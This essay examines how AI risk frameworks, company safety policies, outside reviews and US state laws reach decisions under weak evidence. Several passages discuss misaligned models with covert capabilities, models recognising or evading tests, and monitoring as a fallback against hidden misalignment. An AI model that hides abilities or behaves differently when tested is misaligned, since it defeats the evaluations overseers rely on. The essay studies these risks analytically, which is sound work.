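*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes such choices with a simple rule. An organisation should act only if its confidence that the evidence justifies the action exceeds a threshold, set in advance and set higher where a mistake would be more serious. If confidence falls short, the organisation can gather more evidence, postpone the decision or add controls to compensate for what it doesn't know. The rule mostly describes the problem, because it leaves both the threshold and the method of estimating confidence to the organisation.

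Existing frameworks use six devices to get from weak evidence to a decision:

| Device | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Recording what nobody has measured | The risks found in mapping | A documented gap, ideally with a reason |
| Requiring a process in place of a result | Roles, deadlines and approvals | Proof that people followed the steps |
| An easy proxy test with a safety margin | A score on a simpler task | Permission to skip the harder tests, or an instruction to run them |
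| Safeguards when nobody can rule out a danger | A failed attempt to show that the model is safe enough | Stronger safeguards |
| A written argument with outside review | All the evidence the developer has | A conclusion and a critique of it |
| Expert probability estimates | The judgement of several specialists | A number, usually with a range |

### Records and procedures

Recording a measurement gap takes little effort, but it doesn't settle whether to launch a system. A hospital that follows MEASURE 1.1 and records that it does not measure delayed care can still launch its chatbot the next day. The record is most useful before launch, when the hospital can still arrange to collect the missing data.

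Srivastava and Sah give the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both find it 94 percent accurate. Hospital A introduced the system in a randomised order, so it can compare patients with and without it, and it logs every case in which a doctor overrides the system. Hospital B let doctors use the system as they liked and knows only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can defend a decision to keep the system, although both hospitals found the same accuracy. Hospital B could have randomised too if it had listed its gaps before launch, but it can't do so retroactively.

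A framework can also require a procedure when it cannot require a particular result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

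An outsider can check all of this without a validated measure of risk, and Anthropic commissions such a check about once a year. But the check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the company could publish on time and collect every signature but still misjudge the model's risk.

### An easier test with a margin

Some dangerous abilities are hard to test directly, so a developer tests for an easier-to-measure ability that a model would need first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. To rule this out, Anthropic only had to show that a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails most of those tasks is very unlikely to be able to replace someone whose job includes many of them.

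The proxy test can only rule out the ability to replace a researcher. A model that passes may still be far from having that ability, so a pass is only a reason to start the harder tests. The proxy also becomes less useful as models improve. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and a test of two-to-eight-hour tasks can't rule out much for a model like that.

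A margin gives the developer time to prepare between tests. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In its current policy, Anthropic uses ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an illustration. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months (log 6 / log 9 = 0.82 years). If progress were twice as fast, the margin would last about five months.

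Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the right size. A buffer of that kind protects people only if the developer knows roughly where the dangerous ability begins and ability rises smoothly towards that point, and a developer that knew both of these things would have little need for a proxy.

### Safeguards as the default

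A framework can instead require the developer to show that a model is safe enough. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. If it couldn't, even if only because the results were uncertain, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards.

This is the most protective of the six devices when the safeguards are affordable and effective. It also removes the incentive to avoid testing for a danger, because a developer with no evidence has to pay for the safeguards anyway.

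Requiring safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out a danger is much less useful when nobody knows how to build them. Anthropic has cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A developer that can neither rule out the danger nor build the protection would have to stop, which is when a voluntary framework is under the most pressure. Safeguards can also have gaps, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large one.

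### Written arguments and outside review

A developer with many weak pieces of evidence can combine them in a structured argument, which engineers in aviation and nuclear power call a safety case. The developer states a conclusion, breaks it into claims and gives the evidence for each, so that a critic can challenge a particular claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misaligned models (models with goals their developer did not intend), the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but that review is of limited value when the question is whether people can trust Claude.

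Arguments that depend on many claims can be fragile. If a conclusion needed eight independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all eight were right would be only 66 percent. Anthropic's argument is sturdier because some of its claims are fallbacks for others. For example, Anthropic argues that hidden misalignment is unlikely, and separately that its monitoring would probably limit the harm from some kinds of hidden misalignment.

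An argument can also include evidence that no benchmark covers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

Outside reviewers can find errors that a company missed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

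METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of information that had emerged since the model's release, including the results of its own tests. METR therefore judged that the conclusion was probably right but that the report's argument did not support it.

But reviewers depend on the company for access. For the February report, Anthropic shared a non-public supplement with some results from its internal monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to redact any part of their review or veto its publication. The public might never have learned of a vetoed review. Anthropic made no redactions,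 and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

Reviews also take time. METR published its reviews of the automated research sections in the February and August reports more than ten weeks after each report came out. By then, the company might already have replaced the models that the reports covered.

### Expert probability estimates

A company can also ask experts directly how likely a danger is. Usually several experts give separate estimates and explain their reasons, and an organiser combines them. The organiser can give more weight to estimates from people who have done well on questions with known answers.

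The Brier score is one way to grade past estimates. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. An expert who gave an 80 percent chance to something that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30 percent scores 0.49.

Nobody has a track record of predicting catastrophes caused by AI, so an organiser has to grade experts on other questions and hope that their skill carries over. Forecasts of AI progress give some reason to doubt that it will. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2.

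Even a rough estimate has one advantage over a written argument, which is that the company can use it in a calculation.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has to decide whether to add stronger safeguards to a new model. If the model is safe, the safeguards are unnecessary and cost 1 unit, mostly in engineering and in legitimate users blocked. If the model is dangerous, leaving it unguarded costs 20 units more than guarding it. With p as the chance that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth having when

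20p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent.

Experts put the chance of danger at 10 percent, so without further evidence the developer should add the safeguards. It also has a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 70 percent of safe ones. For 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
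| Test raises an alarm | 80 | 270 | 22.9% |
| Test clears the model | 20 | 630 | 3.1% |

If the test clears the model, the chance of danger falls to 3.1 percent and the developer can drop the safeguards.

Now suppose the test really catches only 50 percent of dangerous models, perhaps because some of them detect that they are being tested. It would then clear 50 dangerous models along with the 630 safe ones. A cleared model would have a 7.4 percent chance of being dangerous, so the safeguards would have to stay. They would also have to stay after an alarm, so the developer would have no reason to run the test.

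The developer can't tell the two cases apart from the result, which is "clear" in both. They differ only in how well someone has validated the test. Adding safeguards to all 1,000 models costs 900 units, one for each safe model that didn't need them. If the developer follows the test and it works as advertised, the cost falls to 670 units: 270 for unneeded safeguards and 400 for the 20 dangerous models it missed. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the cost rises to 1,270 units, which is more than the cost of skipping the test and adding safeguards to every model.

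In this example, the test has to catch at least 68.5 percent of dangerous models before a clear result can justify dropping the safeguards. If it caught 8 of 10 known dangerous models in a trial, the 95 percent interval for its catch rate would run from about 44 to 97 percent, so the true rate could still be too low. Catching 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 71 to 87 percent, which is entirely above the 68.5 percent minimum. But nobody has 100 models that everyone agrees are dangerous. Developers can train models to hide an ability and see whether the test finds it, though a model that learned to hide something by itself may behave differently.

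The other inputs also matter. If the experts' estimate had been 20 percent, a clear result would have left a 6.7 percent chance of danger, and the safeguards would have to stay. If leaving a dangerous model unguarded added 1,000 units of loss instead of 20, the break-even chance would fall to 0.1 percent, and no result from this test could justify removing the safeguards. For a possible catastrophe, the decision can therefore depend more on how bad people think it would be than on the test.

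### Biological weapons: Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not shown that the model had reached the threshold for stronger safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out. Under its policy, that was enough to activate them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The safeguards included better protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are automated filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

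In a statement accompanying a new version of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in assessing biological risk. Its models knew enough to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests were not enough to argue strongly that it was high either, and more testing did not settle the question.

Once the models pass nearly every quick test, dangerous and harmless ones get the same result. In the worked example, a test that raised an alarm for every model would leave the chance of danger at 10 percent, the same as before the test.

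Anthropic also supported a large wet-lab trial, which tests practical laboratory work instead of answers to questions. This is much closer to the real danger, because someone who can recite a procedure may still be unable to carry it out. The results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If time horizons double every four months, leading models at the end of a year-long trial have horizons eight times as long as those of the model that the participants used. An alarming result would still be informative, since newer models are likely to be at least as helpful, but a reassuring one would be weak evidence about the models on sale by then.

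Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to give a definitive answer. It had protected its own models as a precaution, but it acknowledged that its uncertainty was a weak basis for asking the rest of the industry to act.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic's. *AI and Biological Risk*, an essay on forecasting these thresholds, explains that OpenAI's framework has two main levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help, but it treated the model as High as a precaution and switched on the matching safeguards. One was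 a two-stage monitor, in which a fast filter picks out conversations about biology and a second model judges whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning model in August.

Both decisions look right if the chance of danger was more than a few percent and the burden of the safeguards was small compared with the possible harm. Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. But neither company could show that its safeguards were necessary. The absence of an attack doesn't show whether they were, because the safeguards may have worked or the models may never have been dangerous enough to need them.

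The same reasoning may not work for more capable models. If unneeded safeguards caused a loss of 10 units in the worked example instead of 1, the break-even chance would rise from about 5 percent to 33 percent. A developer could then be seriously worried about a model and still conclude that the safeguards were not justified.

### A doubled rate of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has a number in it. Under version 3.4 of its policy, one way to meet the threshold is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which three conditions must hold:

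- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

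Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026 to exclude a disputed case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

#### The August report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but still by a factor below 2. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed even more doubt in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible.

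In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to the private version of the report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

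Nobody can measure the rate of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the statement that the factor was below 2 suggested more certainty than Anthropic had.

#### METR's own estimate

METR also spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR's staff reviewed internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

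Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Lorica and Brinsa report these estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the benchmark index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
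| Employees' informal estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 times |

METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The baseline is also uncertain, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Anthropic's definition refers to the *fastest* sustained rate without much help from AI, and a higher baseline gives a lower ratio.

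The employees' estimate comes from polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR gave it little weight. But a twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a doubling overall. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains this with a simple model in which progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In Anthropic's illustration, if computing power still grows threefold in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient for a combined 81-fold gain. That is three years' normal improvement in algorithms in one year, and Cotra's own range is two to three.

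Researchers need time to think of ideas and computing power to test them. If the two matter about equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they would have to work four to nine times as fast for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the required speedup to about ten times because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, but she calls the figure very uncertain.

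METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most.

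#### Crossing the threshold

Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that the company seemed to have crossed it already. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

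The definition allows this because it counts progress that Anthropic *expects* as well as progress it observes. This is sensible for an early warning, since a company that waited for a clear measurement of 2 might get it only after several more generations of models. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic made the judgement itself.

If a risk report with significant redactions covers a model that crosses the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must assess the full text. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having such a model, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Both rules refer to a model that crosses the threshold, so an announcement based on future models leaves it unclear whether they apply to any model that exists today.

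### Who decides

A written argument gives a lot of discretion to the company that writes it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment is adequate.

The company can also change the threshold that its argument has to address. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but since a 2026 revision it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its models might provide significant uplift to such groups but did not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, which is more specific about the danger. But a model could now fit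 the old wording, which outsiders may have planned around, without meeting the new threshold.

A fixed number limits discretion when there is a standard way to measure it. A driver can't argue with the police about what 35 micrograms means. For the AI research threshold, however, the result depends on which benchmarks the company includes, whose models it compares and which months it uses as the baseline. Depending on those choices, the measured acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A company that wanted to stay below 2 could pick a defensible analysis that gave 1.4 and publish only the result. It would have as much discretion as it would in a written argument, but fewer people would notice.

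An argument that lays out such choices is therefore better than a number that hides them. But if a company redacts the main evidence, readers can't check its argument any better than they could check a bare number. A numerical limit is also harder to loosen unnoticed, since a company has to raise it from 2 to 3 openly but can lower its standard for a "strong argument" without changing the wording.

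A company could use its estimate of the rate of progress to trigger an outside assessment, instead of using it to settle whether the company has met the threshold. It would publish a plausible range for the rate, and a range that included 2 would be enough to require the assessment. Anthropic applied this rule to biological weapons in 2025, when being unable to rule out the danger was enough to trigger stronger requirements. Its current policy counts the AI research threshold as met only if the company determines that it is. In August, Anthropic wrote in a private report that a factor above 2 was plausible. Under the 2025 rule, that doubt would have triggered the stronger requirements three months before the company announced that it had met the threshold.

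## What adopters do and what is known about the effects

Anthropic has an officer in charge of its safety policy and commissions outside reviews of its risk reports. An ordinary company that adopts a framework usually has neither, and it often buys its AI from someone else. A hypothetical furniture retailer with 400 employees and shops in Texas and Colorado uses a chatbot for customer service, a tool that ranks job applicants and a program that forecasts sales. Its managers decide to follow the AI RMF.

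### Adoption step by step

1. **Inventory.** Staff list every AI system, its supplier, its purpose and the people it affects. They may also find systems that nobody approved, such as a free chatbot that a shop manager uses to write staff appraisals.
2. **Choice of provisions.** The managers pick, say, 25 of the 72 subcategories and note why they left out the rest.
3. **Owners.** Each system gets a named person with the authority to switch it off. The head of personnel takes the ranking tool.
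4. **Tests.** Each owner chooses how to measure the system's main risks.
5. **Records.** The owners file the results, the supplier's documents and a list of what they did not measure.
6. **Review.** The managers go through the file twice a year, and again after an incident or a major update.

Staff can complete the inventory, choose the provisions and list the owners without measuring anything. For example, they can check whether the ranking tool has an owner. Difficulties begin when the owners choose tests.

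The head of personnel asks the supplier how good the ranking tool is, and the supplier reports 92 percent accuracy. This means the tool agrees with past recruiters 92 percent of the time, so it could repeat their prejudices and still score well. She then checks the retailer's own figures, which show that the tool shortlisted 20 of 100 male applicants and 15 of 100 female applicants. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the traditional 80 percent line for disparate impact, but a gap of five people among 200 applicants could easily be chance. The retailer won't have enough applicants to settle the question for years.

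The person filling in the form can truthfully tick a box marked "bias test completed". The managers who review the file can see that someone ran a test, but they have no standard for judging whether it was a good one. So they check for the tick and stop asking how large the risk is, and the framework becomes a checklist.

Enríquez (2025) argues in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* that risk standards supply criteria but no data, useful metrics or accurate models, and that managers without technical training fill the gap with paperwork. He calls this a "checklist placebo". He makes an argument about the mechanism but doesn't count how many companies do this.

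The lack of mature measures also doesn't justify every checklist, because some risks can already be measured. In one of Enríquez's examples, a dataset covers five people, and only Peter is 51. If a company deletes the names, anyone who knows Peter's age can still identify him. A company can count such cases in its own data in an afternoon, so one that ticks a privacy box without counting them has failed to use an available measure.

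After all six steps, the retailer can make some claims truthfully and not others:

| Claim | Is it justified? |
|---|---|
| "We follow the AI RMF." | Yes, but it tells customers little unless the retailer lists the provisions it chose |
| "Every AI system we know of has a named owner." | Yes |
| "We tested our hiring tool for bias." | Yes, if the retailer also gives the sample and the result |
| "Our hiring tool is fair." | No |
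| "Our remaining risk is within our tolerance." | Not for any risk it hasn't measured |
| "NIST has approved our use of AI." | No, because NIST does not certify adopters |

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The tool's supplier may hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is stronger evidence than its own claims. ISO writes the standard, but independent certification bodies issue the certificates, normally after a two-stage audit. The auditors first read the supplier's documents to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and sample records to see whether it does what the documents describe. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

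The company defines the scope of its management system, and the certificate states that scope. A supplier could hold a certificate that covers its payroll software but not its hiring tool. The company also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out others. A buyer who sees only a logo on a website doesn't know the scope or which controls were left out.

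If the supplier set itself a target of 90 percent accuracy, the auditors could confirm that it had written the target down, run the test and acted on the result. They would not normally test the tool themselves, and they have no agreed figure to compare the 90 percent with. So a retailer that wants to know whether the tool treats women fairly still has to ask for the test results.

### Counting adopters

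Adopters of the AI RMF don't have to register with NIST or anyone else, so no complete list exists. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report written for NIST, acknowledges that adoption of a standard is difficult to measure and suggests several signals, including purchases and downloads, citations, surveys, and checks of whether companies' published documents match what a standard prescribes.

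These signals can differ a lot for the same company. The retailer might download the AI RMF ten times and adopt it once. In a survey, it would probably answer yes to "Does your organisation use the AI RMF?" and no to "Have you measured the main risks of every AI system you use?"

Survey results also depend on who replies. If a pollster writes to 1,000 companies and 60 of the 100 that answer say they use the framework, the headline figure is 60 percent. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6 percent, if none of the other 900 use it, to 96 percent, if all of them do. Companies with an AI governance team are probably more likely to answer a survey about AI governance, so the headline figure is more likely to be too high than too low. A published percentage is therefore of little use without the sample, the response rate and the question asked.

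Published documents are easier to check, and the developers of the most capable models have published theirs.

### Grading twelve developers' policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first released in December 2025) grades the safety policies of twelve companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. The researchers all worked on the study at SaferAI, a group that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every risk it covers.

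Each policy got a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A score of 0 means the policy doesn't mention the subject, and 50 means it covers the subject moderately well, with important gaps. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored the fourth, on governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The criteria had different weights within each group, but the four groups counted equally towards the total.

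Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best-scoring policy on every criterion:

| Group of criteria | Median | Copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
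| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies could greatly improve their governance scores by copying a competitor, because risk committees and internal audits are long-established practices in banking and power generation. Copying helps much less with risk analysis, where companies have to set tolerances and find measurable indicators of risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that mature methods for this may not exist yet. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance that outsiders could check.

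Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for risks they had not already identified, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. Missing measures are a poor explanation for these scores, because a company doesn't need a validated measure to promise that it will hire people to search a model for unexpected dangers. OpenAI made a similar promise in an earlier version of its policy, which included a team effort to identify new categories of risk as they emerged.

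The study grades companies' written policies, not their conduct or the harm their models cause. A careful company with a short policy would score worse than one that publishes good promises and breaks them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its policy committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company also gets credit for having a capability threshold, even one too high to be useful.

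The ranking is fragile too. Anthropic beat OpenAI by one point. If the governance group is left out and the other three count equally, OpenAI leads by 33 percent to 29, and the Emirati company G42 falls from third place to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy. The low scores overall are more robust than the order, since no company reached 50 percent in any group. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that the researchers graded.

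### When a law gives credit for following a framework

A legislature can turn a voluntary framework into a legal defence. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code that took effect on 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. It also requires health providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. Only the state attorney general can sue under the chapter, and a company first has 60 days to fix a violation. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

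A company is not liable if it discovers the violation itself from feedback, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines or through an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. A company that discovers the violation in any of the other ways has the defence without following a framework.

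The Texas legislature did not define substantial compliance in this chapter. NIST's profile contains more than 200 suggested actions, all optional. A judge would have to decide how many of those actions are enough, and whether a badly designed test counts as completing one.

A court that credits a company for following a framework with unvalidated tests is crediting effort. This is easier to defend in Texas, because the company's review must also have found the violation, which is some evidence that the review works. If a clinic's review discovers that its Spanish forms lack the notice about AI, for example, that finding doesn't depend on whether the clinic's other tests are valid.

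Unvalidated tests are a bigger problem when the question is whether a company took reasonable care. The Texas chapter presumes that it did, and the other side must prove otherwise. Experts could disagree in court about whether a test was good enough, with no agreed standard to settle it. The judge might look to what other companies do. If every retailer relies on the supplier's accuracy figure, relying on it could look reasonable even though the figure doesn't measure bias. But American courts don't have to accept common practice as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them.

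The Texas rules also make honest records risky. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand any metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and any limitations it knows about. If a retailer had written down "we cannot tell whether this tool disadvantages women", it would have to hand that over. It could avoid this by never checking, although a careful investigator would ask why it hadn't.

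#### Colorado's replaced law

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI act that went further than Texas's, but it later repealed and replaced the act. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that the original act would have required organisations to manage the risks of certain high-risk systems they used. It also offered a defence to a company that discovered and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework.

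That act never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the original act was due to start on 30 June. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

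The new duties, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), apply from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. They clearly cover the retailer's ranking tool. Its supplier must describe the tool's intended uses and known limitations. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain what part the tool played. A rejected applicant can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. Both companies must keep records for three years.

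The retailer can do all of this without a validated measure of bias, and an inspector can check most of it from the file. But a supplier has to disclose only the limitations it knows about, so one that never tested its tool for bias has less to disclose than one that tested it and found a problem.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the law's start date. The attorney general's rules for applying the law were still in draft in late October, when Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The state had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

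Stelling and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write them vaguely.

### Whether frameworks reduce harm

NIST promised in its roadmap to measure the effectiveness of the AI RMF. It planned to work with evaluation experts and adopters, collect their experiences and use the lessons in later versions. So far, nobody has shown whether companies that follow the framework cause less harm than they would without it.

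Lane's January 2026 report proposes a way to find out for AI standards, and much of it would work for frameworks too. She found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and even less on standards for new technologies. An evaluator using her approach would:

1. write down a theory of change, which is an account of how the experts' time becomes a standard, how companies come to use it and what should improve as a result;
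2. choose a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the standard;
3. collect data on both groups, ideally before the standard comes into use;
4. compare the changes in the two groups;
5. use the findings to improve the next standard.

Her main example is record matching. A government agency that wants to combine benefit records with earnings records must decide whether "J. Smith" in one file is "John Smith" in the other. Two files with a million rows each give a trillion possible pairs, so agencies increasingly use AI for this. If the software makes more mistakes with some groups' names, people in those groups may wrongly lose benefits. A standard for reporting such errors might help agencies notice and reduce them.

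Suppose, using invented figures, that agencies that adopt the standard cut their error rate from 8 to 5 percent in a year. Agencies that didn't adopt it went from 7 to 5.5 percent, probably because the software got better everywhere. Subtracting their 1.5-point drop from the adopters' 3-point drop leaves 1.5 points to credit to the standard. Economists call this method difference in differences. It works only if the two groups would have improved equally without the standard.

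Companies that adopt a standard often differ from those that don't, even before they adopt it. An earlier draft of *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024) gives the example of LEED, a standard for green buildings. The companies that helped develop LEED and adopted it early were probably different from other companies to begin with, so a simple comparison would make the standard look more effective than it was. The same is likely true for AI, because a company that volunteers for a risk framework probably has more careful managers than one that doesn't.

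Lane has not yet applied the method to any AI standard. Record matching is also an unusually favourable example, because two records either belong to the same person or don't, and an evaluator can check a sample. To find out whether the AI RMF reduces harm from chatbots, an evaluator would need a count of the harm, which adopters don't have.

Counting reported incidents would not show whether adoption reduces harm, because adopters look harder for incidents. Suppose an adopter's chatbots harm 40 customers in a year and the company discovers 30 of the cases. A non-adopter's chatbots harm 80 customers and it discovers 10. If both companies report every case they find, the adopter will look three times as dangerous, although it did half as much harm.

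A randomized trial could test whether adopting the framework makes companies better at catching problems. NIST could recruit 200 companies, choose half of them at random and help those adopt the framework. A year later, it could offer all 200 a trial chatbot with known faults and see which companies notice the faults before putting it to use. Random assignment should spread careful and careless managers about evenly across the two groups, and the evaluators would know which faults there were to find because they had planted them. The trial wouldn't show how much harm the framework prevents in real life.

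Final results could take much longer. Lane cites agricultural research, where investments most commonly took 11 to 20 years to pay off, though she thinks the speed of AI development may shorten the wait.

### Adopting now or waiting

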